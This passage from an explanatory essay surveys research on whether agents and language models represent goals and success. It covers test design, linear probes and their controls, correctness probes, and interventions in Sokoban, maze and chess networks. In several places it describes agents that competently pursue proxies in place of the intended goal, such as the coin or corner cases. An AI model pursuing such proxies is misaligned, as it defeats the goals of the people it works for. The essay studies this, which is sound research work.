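| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are ten situations, but when there are a thousand, all the effort goes into search and the result is ten times better than tuning could achieve.

The model depends heavily on each situation needing a different policy. If a thousand games need only ten policies between them, N is ten. CoinRun has an endless supply of levels, but the same few habits work in all of them. Search may also require a large minimum amount of resources to build. If even the simplest search procedure required 12,000 units, training with 10,000 would never produce one, however varied the tasks. The model also leaves out the time that search takes at every decision.

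The model also doesn't specify what the search looks for. If the coin is at the far right in all thousand games, an agent that searches for ways to get to the right wins every game. Better search could even make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a more accurate model of its actions' effects will be less clumsy, but if it judges outcomes wrongly, it will also pursue the wrong ones more competently. So varied rules may favour a general search procedure, but they favour searching for the right thing only if the variety separates the goal from its proxies.

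Ruthenis's extra step, from "all these tricks win" to an agent that represents winning, is also open to doubt. Knowing that every key opens its lock doesn't help anyone cut a new key. To benefit from a general idea of winning, the agent must know what would count as a win in a new game. If the only sign is a reward it hasn't yet received, the idea gives it nothing to aim at on the first attempt. Variety in training might then favour exploring efficiently and noticing what brings reward, which is useful but different from representing winning.

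### Stored solutions and a selector

Alternatively, the agent could keep its separate tricks and learn to select among them. Ruthenis replies that a thousand specialists with a manager couldn't play game 1,001. That is right if the new game is unlike the others, but if it resembles game 12, the manager can use that game's specialist and may do quite well.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós et al., 2023) tests this alternative in a small, clean setting. Each task is a hidden linear rule that relates inputs to outputs. A transformer sees some examples from one task and has to predict the next output. For a learner that knows the list of training tasks, the best strategy on those tasks is to average the rules' predictions, giving more weight to rules that fit the examples better. In effect, the learner stores a solution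 for each training task and uses the examples to select among them.

That method is weak on new tasks. Suppose the training rules were "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the new rule is "multiply by 1.8". After enough examples, the selector picks the closest training rule, "multiply by 1", so for an input of 10 it predicts 10 instead of 18.

With up to about 64 (2⁶) training tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the selector, and it couldn't solve new tasks. With enough tasks, it stopped relying on the list and could solve new ones. For a small transformer, this change came at about 2,900 (2¹¹·⁵) tasks. Above that, it learned much as if it had an unlimited supply of tasks, and training it four times as long gave similar results.

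The transformer stopped using the list even though the list was still the best guide to its training tasks. This counts against the idea that a network will keep stored solutions as long as they are useful, and it is the best support here for Ruthenis's conclusion. But these tasks are all of one kind, and a fairly simple general method solves them. A thousand games with different rules have much less in common, so there is no reason to expect the same change at 2,900 games, or to assume that it must happen at all.

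XLand, a 2021 project by DeepMind, is closer to the case Ruthenis describes. It generated a wide range of games in simulated three-dimensional worlds, and its agents made progress on many goals held out of training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. But the agents received a readable description of each goal, built from relations they had met before, such as being near an object. This is evidence that agents can learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts, but not that they could have inferred a goal nobody had described.

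The training environment matters as well as the number of tasks. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of agents based on language models, how well training carries over to other domains depends on how much information the environment contains and how complex its planning is. Training on Sokoban alone carried over well even to realistic domains. The study covered few domains, and the paper describes its evidence as indicative.

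### When the agent collects its own data

In these experiments, someone other than the agent chose the levels. An agent that learns by acting also determines part of its own data. If its description of the world is poor, it may act in ways that keep it from seeing evidence of the problem.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove a result of this kind for active inference, a theory in which an agent values actions for both their expected reward and the information they should yield. The agent plays K episodes of H steps each in an environment with finitely many states and actions, without knowing the transition probabilities. It selects a state abstraction from a set of candidates by scoring how well each predicts its own labels, and does not try to reconstruct the underlying states. In some environments, such an agent's total regret grows in proportion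 to H × K, so its average regret per step does not shrink to zero. This happens because an abstraction that merges states with different best actions can still predict its own labels well, and the data the agent collects while using it never contradict it.

For example, suppose that at each step an agent is in a red room or a blue room with equal probability, whatever it did before. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 in the red room, and pressing the right button gives a reward of 1 in the blue room. An abstraction that labels both rooms "room" always predicts the next label correctly, while one that distinguishes the colours is right only half the time and so gets a lower score. But an agent that can't tell the rooms apart earns an average of 0.5 per step, while the best agent earns 1.

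In this example, colour and button together predict every reward, which is evidence against the coarse abstraction, but the agent's scoring doesn't use it. Kandemir and Çelikok show that GOLF, an algorithm that evaluates all candidates by how well they account for value, avoids the problem. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. This result requires that each observation belong to exactly one hidden state, that rewards depend only on the hidden state, and that the candidates be able to express the right answer.

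Making the agent predict everything it observes doesn't reliably solve the problem. Kandemir and Çelikok also prove that an active inference agent that is curious about its observations can prefer a worse action merely because that action produces many different observations. The agent's regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, provided there are at least 2K + 2 states.

Attending to reward also doesn't fully protect an agent that stops exploring. Suppose pushing a door carries a penalty of 0.1. If the agent has the key, the door opens and the agent gets a reward of 1. Otherwise the door stays shut. The agent arrives with the key one time in twenty, but its description of the situation leaves the key out. A push therefore yields 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 on average, so the agent learns not to push. A push with the key would yield 0.9, but because the agent no longer pushes, it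 gets no further chance to notice the difference.

### Designing a test

Suppose a maze agent goes to a red cross when its instruction is "red cross". To find out what it has learned, a tester can start by listing every feature that accompanied success in training, such as the target's colour, shape, location and distance from a wall. The test levels should then separate these features, one at a time where possible. Levels that differ only in their walls won't help, however many there are.

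Two controls make the results easier to interpret. One is a set of levels with the target in a new place and nothing else to attract the agent. If the agent wanders or gets stuck there, it may lack the skill to reach the target. The other is the invisible target from the CoinRun experiment, which measures how often the agent hits a target by accident. If that happens in 30% of levels, an agent that ignores a visible target will usually hit it 21 to 39 times in 100 levels, so a score of 35 is no evidence that the agent is looking for the target.

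The tester should also score the telling levels separately, because a high overall score can hide failure on all of them.

To test for a goal-general representation, the designer has to leave some goals out of training. Three colours and four shapes give twelve possible targets. The designer could train the agent on nine and hold out the red ring, the blue cross and the black diamond. The agent still meets every colour and every shape in training, so it has the parts it needs. The tester then gives the instruction "red ring" in mazes that contain a red ring, a red cross and a blue ring. An agent that selects the closest routine it has should go to the red cross or the blue ring, both of which were training goals.

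| What the agent does | What this favours |
| --- | --- |
| Succeeds only in mazes from training | Memorised routes |
| Copes with new mazes but goes to the target's old location | A location proxy |
| Finds moved targets, but takes the red cross or blue ring when the instruction is "red ring" | Stored routines with a selector |
| Goes to the red ring from the first attempt, wherever it is | A representation that combines colour and shape for new goals |

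The first attempts matter most, as in the tests on animals, because the agent may learn the new goal during the test. Even the last result covers only goals made of a colour and a shape, so instructions such as "the ring farthest from the door" would need their own training and held-out cases. The agent might also succeed by searching, as with the Sokoban planner, so the amount of computation it uses is worth recording.

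If the agent trained in several stages, the mazes should include targets from the earlier stages, since it may still prefer them. If the agent's own choices produced its training data, the tester should start it in situations it normally avoids, such as in front of the door with the key in hand.

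## Is the property present in the network's activations?

An agent that goes to the red ring on its first attempt may recognise that the ring matches its instruction, or it may have got there by some kind of search. A researcher can learn more by examining the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. The researcher can train a probe, a small classifier, to read a property from these numbers.

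### Building a probe for success

Suppose a maze agent gets an instruction that names one of the twelve targets from the earlier example, such as "red cross" or "blue ring". The researcher records the activations of one layer whenever the agent stands in front of an object, and labels the recording a success if that object is the one in the instruction. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe computes the score

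s = w · h + b,

which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that successes score higher than failures, and leaves the agent's network unchanged. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC (or simply AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

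If the instruction is always "red cross", the labels for "success" and "a red cross is ahead" are identical, so the probe only has to detect red crosses. To separate the two, the data must pair every instruction with every object, so that a red cross counts as a success under one instruction and a failure under the others. The probe might still learn a separate test for each instruction. The researcher can check for this by training the probe on nine instructions and testing it on the other three.

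| What the probe has learned | "Red cross" only, new mazes | All nine training instructions, new mazes | Three held-out instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A red cross is ahead | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A separate test for each training instruction | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The object matches the instruction | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agent must not have trained on the held-out instructions either. If it trained on all twelve, a probe that passes shows only that the network represents success the same way across familiar goals.

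Success rates also need to be balanced across goals. If half the data come from a goal the agent achieves 90% of the time and half from a goal it achieves 10% of the time, a probe that reads only the goal gets an AUROC of 0.90 without any information about what the agent is doing.

A linear probe is useful here because it can't itself compare the instruction with the object. If some activations record the instruction and others record the object, but nothing compares them, the probe can only add a score for one to a score for the other. It then can't separate matches from mismatches, for the same reason that a single perceptron unit can't compute parity for two switches. So if a linear probe succeeds on crossed data, the comparison must already be in the activations. Success with a hidden-layer probe wouldn't show this, because that probe could make the comparison itself.

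### When the probe does the work

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They studied ELMo, a network that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these tags, so a probe had to memorise them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

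| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the 1,000-unit probe's score is poor evidence about ELMo because that probe can learn almost any labelling of words.

Testing a probe on held-out goals guards against memorisation, but the probe may still compute the property itself. For example, a network might only copy the states of a panel's ten switches into ten activations. A probe with two hidden units, one that fires if at least two switches are on and one that fires if at least three are, could then compute "exactly two on". The probe is far too small to memorise random labels for all 1,024 settings, so its selectivity is high even though the network only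 copied its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That doesn't follow if "encodes" means that the network computed the property. A better check is to train the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network, since even random weights mix the inputs in ways that a probe can use.

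Low selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored so high on random tags (74.48%) that it appeared to be the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's representation can't help a probe learn random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same random tag, so a probe can do the control task purely by memorizing each word's tag, which isn't enough for the real task.

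### Success or an easy question?

Several recent studies train probes on language models to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. Many of these probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. There is no answer to assess yet, so the probe can only pick up how likely the model is to succeed, and it may not distinguish this from how easy the question is.

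In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before it wrote any code. The probe predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881 across 444 programming tasks. The length of the task description alone gave 0.657. Di Cicco then used a linear fit to subtract the part of each activation that length predicted. The probe still reached 0.842, so it used more than length. But the tasks also varied in difficulty, which subtracting length doesn't remove, so the probe may have relied partly on difficulty.

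*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested how well linear probes on a model's activations predict a problem's difficulty for humans and the model's own success rate. It used about 4,000 competition maths problems with records of student performance. Across five model settings, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for humans and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. A baseline that used only the words of the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 and 0.25 to 0.47, respectively. The activations therefore carry some information about the model's own chances of success that the baseline does not capture, but the probes predict difficulty for humans much better.

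The probes also became less accurate when a model reasoned for longer. On three maths datasets, raising the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One possible reason is that the outcome depends more on what happens during the reasoning, which the probe has no access to. Some of the information may also have been in the activations but harder for a linear probe to extract, since a nonlinear probe reached 0.76. For one small model, question length alone predicted the outcome better than the linear probe did, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.68.

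Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether such a signal carries over to other subjects. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each, they averaged the activations for trivia questions that the model answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the averages as a "correctness direction". They compared this probe with a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text. The ranges of AUROC across the six models were:

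| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Text classifier trained on trivia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier did slightly better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe transferred much better to most other subjects. On the word problems, which require several steps of reasoning, the probe's accuracy was close to chance. Directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that some of them picked up cues specific to one dataset. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports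 that earlier work by Orgad and colleagues also found that such probes transfer between similar tasks and fail on very different ones. These results are evidence against a single, easily readable signal for "this will succeed" in these models.

The direction may also reflect confidence. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" scored lowest, and the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein. Familiarity with a name would produce the same pattern. These results support the third of the four grades of representation described at the start, in which a system predicts success from features, which may well be proxies.

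### Holding the question fixed

A better design gives the probe both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data to a model's behaviour, pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer and reads the activations after the answer. Each question therefore appears once with each label, so a probe that uses only the question scores exactly 0.5.

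A probe could still learn which answers tend to be right. To prevent this, each answer could be right for one question and wrong for another, as "Paris" is for the capitals of France and Peru. If the probe then worked on questions from subjects it hadn't trained on, that would be fairly good evidence that the network represents "achieves the goal" in a way that generalizes across goals, at least those of the form "answer this question".

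Probes can also predict correctness partway through a model's reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, before any answer appeared, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The sample had only 45 wrong answers out of 412. A language model fine-tuned to read the text predicted about as well across questions, so this result doesn't require access to the first model's activations. But some signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question, which question difficulty can't explain.

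Other correlates also need controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching activations from a model's written reasoning into the model would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning recovered it more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

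Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained linear probes to predict when agents that act over many steps would fail in a crafting game and a shopping simulation. They used three small language models and tested each probe only on tasks it had not been trained on. In the first round, classifiers that saw only simple features of the agent's behaviour, such as the length of its output and its confidence in each word, were barely better than chance. The probes generally did much better, although for one model in the shopping simulation they became informative only after two rounds. In the best setting, stopping attempts that seemed bound to fail cut the generated text by 60.2%, with a target of keeping 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

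This is useful in practice and shows that the signal carries over to new tasks of the same kind. However, the signal could come from task difficulty, because items with longer recipes are probably harder to craft. The crafting data contain eight attempts at each task, so comparing successes with failures on the same task would be a stricter test.

### Units that track expected reward

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for individual units that carry this kind of information. They define the value of a partly written solution as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. They trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict this value, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of a layer's units. They call these units value neurons,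 by analogy with the brain.

Before the model began its answer, the value neurons predicted whether it would be correct with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two datasets. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted correctness better than the value neurons on both datasets. The value neuron figures also use the best pruning level in each case, which may inflate them. These results are weak evidence that the neurons represent anything beyond how hard the question is.

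Xu and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second group of units, which they call dopamine neurons. These track the change in value from one paragraph of a solution to the next. If a paragraph raises the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 80%, the change is +0.5 without discounting. The researchers had three models write four candidates for each next paragraph of a maths solution and used a probe for this change to choose among them. The models solved 72.3% of the problems on average, compared with 66.1% when the researchers chose at random and 67.3% when they used the model's own estimate of correctness. All four candidates belong to the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the gain. This supports the view that the models represent whether a partial plan is working, and that this representation applies to new problems, though only within mathematics.

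Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero also cut a model's accuracy on a maths test from 75.2% to 37.0%, but hardly changed its recall of facts. Switching off random units made no clear difference to its maths accuracy. Xu and colleagues call this preliminary because the chosen neurons may overlap with units that have unusually large activations, and disrupting those could damage reasoning for reasons unrelated to value.

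### A goal on a map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed for the goal itself. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text version of a grid with walls and a goal square, and had it choose one move at a time. Their probe took the activations from just before the model started reasoning, along with the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was in that square. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with 1,024 hidden units classified about 75.7% of squares correctly, and a linear probe about 39.1%. The larger probe's best guess at the goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even on 15 × 15 grids.

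Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly, but the gap between the linear probe and the larger one may come from the probe's design. A linear probe adds up its inputs, so a change in the activations moves the "goal" score of every square by the same amount. Even if two activations stored the goal's coordinates perfectly, the probe would have no direct way to pick a different square on each grid. The larger probe can compare each square's position with those coordinates, but it is about the size of the probe that memorised most of Hewitt and Liang's random tags.

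To represent "this route reaches the goal", the network needs more than the goal's location, so the researchers also tried to decode the agent's upcoming moves. They got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model's reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, they got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Guessing each move independently would succeed 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is too low because an agent often keeps going in one direction. If it continues straight 70% of the time, guessing one direction and repeating it gets all five moves right 6% of the time. So there is good evidence that the network represents the goal's rough location and the next move, for goals anywhere on the grid, but much less evidence that it represents whether a whole route succeeds.

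### Encoded without being needed

A probe can also find a property that the network had no reason to learn. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any judgement. A probe on this network could still tell past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time. The figure was 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on as much data with mixed tenses. The probe's test sentences used different verbs from its training sentences, so it hadn't just memorised the verbs.

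Most of this information came from the word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an earlier model had learned for each word from a large body of text. When the networks started with random embeddings, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In a simpler experiment, networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers added a "c" to half the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it had no bearing on the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

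The past-tense network is a counterexample to the claim that a system learns an abstraction only if it can exploit it, if "exploit" means that the property helps with the training task. Tense may have been useful earlier, when the embeddings were learned, because it helps to predict neighbouring words. That is a fair explanation of the 82.8%, but it doesn't explain the network that started with random embeddings. This explanation also makes the claim almost impossible to test for large language models, because their pretraining covers so much text that nearly any property could have been useful somewhere.

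A better reply is that the networks didn't learn the unneeded property. The "c" was in the input, and the networks failed to discard every trace of it. "Achieves the goal" is different because it depends on how a plan relates to a goal, so a network can't copy it from the input. If a probe can read a representation of that relation, the representation is therefore less likely to be a by-product, provided that probes on the raw input and on an untrained network do clearly worse.

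An agent may fail to use a representation that would improve its choices. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a linear probe could predict from an agent's activations whether the agent needed a tool, such as a search engine, even when the agent didn't act accordingly. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the agent's response to match the probe's prediction, the agent balanced accuracy and efficiency better than it did with either of two prompting methods.

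## Does behaviour depend on the representation?

A probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a network stores its next move in two activations, u and v, which always agree, but only u affects what the network does. A probe can read the move equally well from either and will probably give weight to both, but the move changes only if u is reversed. Deliberately changing an activation to test whether behaviour changes as predicted is called an intervention.

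### What counts as a pass

A researcher can set activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from another input (patching) or add a chosen vector to them (steering). Ablation is the simplest, but its results can be hard to interpret. Performance may fall only because later layers receive values unlike any in training, or it may stay high because the network has a second copy of the information.

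Steering gives clearer results if the researcher predicts the behaviour in advance. A change that merely damages the agent can easily make it fail a level, but will rarely make it complete the level by a particular, unusual route. The predicted behaviour should appear when the agent is steered in the chosen direction, but not when equally large changes are made in other directions.

Random directions become a less demanding control as networks grow. Among 32 activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.18 with any direction that matters (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Among 768 activations, the cosine is about 0.04, so a random vector barely overlaps with any given direction that matters. A more demanding control is a vector of the same size that carries other information the network uses. It also helps to give the agent more than two routes, because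 with only two, anything that turns it away from one may send it down the other.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied these ideas to a network that plays Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make the level unsolvable.

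Unlike Dittadi and Bolander's Sokoban planner, this network has no part that predicts the effects of moves and no separate goal test. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from 250 million moves. Each of its three layers holds 32 activations for every square of the board. The network runs through the layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Because the network is recurrent, it can carry an unfinished computation over from one tick or move to the next.

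Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans would represent two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They trained linear probes to predict each square's values from only the 32 activations at that square. On new levels, these probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores the information about a square at that square.

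The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network also revises them. In one level, the arrows first led a box along the obvious route, which was blocked, and then changed to a longer one that worked. In another, the network switched which box was to go to which target.

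These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they were selected. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five moves in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded arrows predicted its later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks. This might only show that the network was settling on a plan, since an agent that commits to a bad plan is predictable too. But such pauses also help the agent solve more levels, and this benefit appeared in training at about the time the arrows became easy to decode.

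For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in others it had to push the last box to its target. Each type had 25 designs in eight orientations, making 200 levels. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. To change this, they used the vector w that a probe had learned for a particular answer and added it to the activations g at a square:

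g′ = g + w.

They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from untrained probes. The success rates were:

| Layer changed | Walking: trained probe | Walking: random | Pushing: trained probe | Pushing: random |
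| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. For walking at layer 3, their success rate averaged 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across five sets of vectors, so at least one set must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. This is probably because the levels had only two routes, so disrupting the short one was sometimes enough to make the agent take the long one. The result for pushing at layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors hardly ever produced the long route there. In the examples that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, as it should if a changed plan caused the behaviour.

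### How the network builds its plans

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same type of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found a representation of the plan that affects behaviour and predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more ticks before it has to commit itself.

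In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation for every square. In 59 of them, called path channels, the activations describe future movement. For instance, a high activation for a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. One can read the plan from these channels without a probe.

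To test their labels, they erased what chosen channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The path group is larger, but erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent choose a different next move. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for vectors from probes. For the channels that track the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the difference to the probes, which also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, like v in the opening example. The best result, 99.7%, came from channels that hold only the next move, so strong control over behaviour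 is not by itself evidence of a plan.

The network builds its plans through the weights between channels. Some weights extend a path by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones let it turn. One set extends paths forward from boxes, and another extends them backward from targets. Obstacles contribute negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two directions are active at the same square, they suppress each other and only the stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the connections between "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

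This mechanism compares plans, but the activations on a path don't reflect its length, even though each move lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the growing path connects to the target sooner. Connecting first is therefore a proxy for being shorter, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to extend the network's abilities. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where paths are short. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, longer paths became stable and the network solved a 40 × 40 level.

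### Moving the target in a maze

The cheese-seeking maze agent, which sometimes went to the top right corner instead, has a representation that is easier to edit. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports that 11 of 128 channels about halfway through the network track the location of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid, so the 128 channels have 32,768 activations in total. Setting just one of them to a large positive value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese.

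To measure this, they removed the cheese from small mazes and aimed the agent at each square in turn. The geometric mean probability per step of moving along the direct path was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at each step would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to aim for. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

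A patching test provides a better control. The researchers replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. Both replacements came from ordinary mazes, so the difference is good evidence that the cheese location represented in these channels affects the agent's move. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information.

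The channels represent where the cheese is, but not necessarily how much the agent wants it. The researchers subtracted activations recorded without cheese from those recorded with it to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to head for the cheese, often as if it couldn't see any, but adding it didn't make the agent more likely to do so.

### Looking ahead in chess

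A chess network may have to represent moves that neither player has made yet. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network inside the engine Leela Chess Zero without the engine's usual search through possible games. The network receives a position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through its 15 layers, with separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

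In one chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of what follows, its activations at h4 should affect that choice.

The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. For each, they made a small change to the board that altered the stronger network's choice but had little effect on the weaker one. They then copied the stronger network's activations for the altered board into its processing of the original, one square and layer at a time. At layer 10, copying in the activations for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the square of the first move, which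 should both obviously matter, the most influential of the remaining squares had an average effect of only 0.55, which lowers 50% to 37%.

A single connection often carries information from the later square to the earlier one. Removing it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 connections in the same component had a much smaller effect. A probe identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

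These results concern difficult puzzles that the network solves, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. They also concern only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs that the network considers moves further ahead. To test whether the network weighs alternatives, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the network compares them. But Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

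A representation can also influence a decision without determining it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each would produce. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer produced the right move but the final output was wrong. The network's representation of future moves still affected the output in these puzzles, in much the same way as in the solved ones, but the last layers shifted the output towards safer moves.

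Steering the network to give less weight to threats recovered the right move in 71.7% of these cases, while random vectors recovered it much less often. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a preference for safety overrides solutions the network has already found. This is plausible, but the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Part of its effect may therefore come from making the network play more boldly, which helps in puzzles where the winning move is often a sacrifice.

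The network has another output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the overridden puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose. The network could therefore rank the two positions correctly when given them as inputs, but its choice of move didn't match that ranking. Of everything in these studies, this output is the closest to "this achieves the goal", but the goal is always to win at chess.

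### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models produce text one token at a time, so a model could write a line of verse without knowing how it will end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, writes this way. In the main example, the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it" and the model's second line ends in "rabbit".

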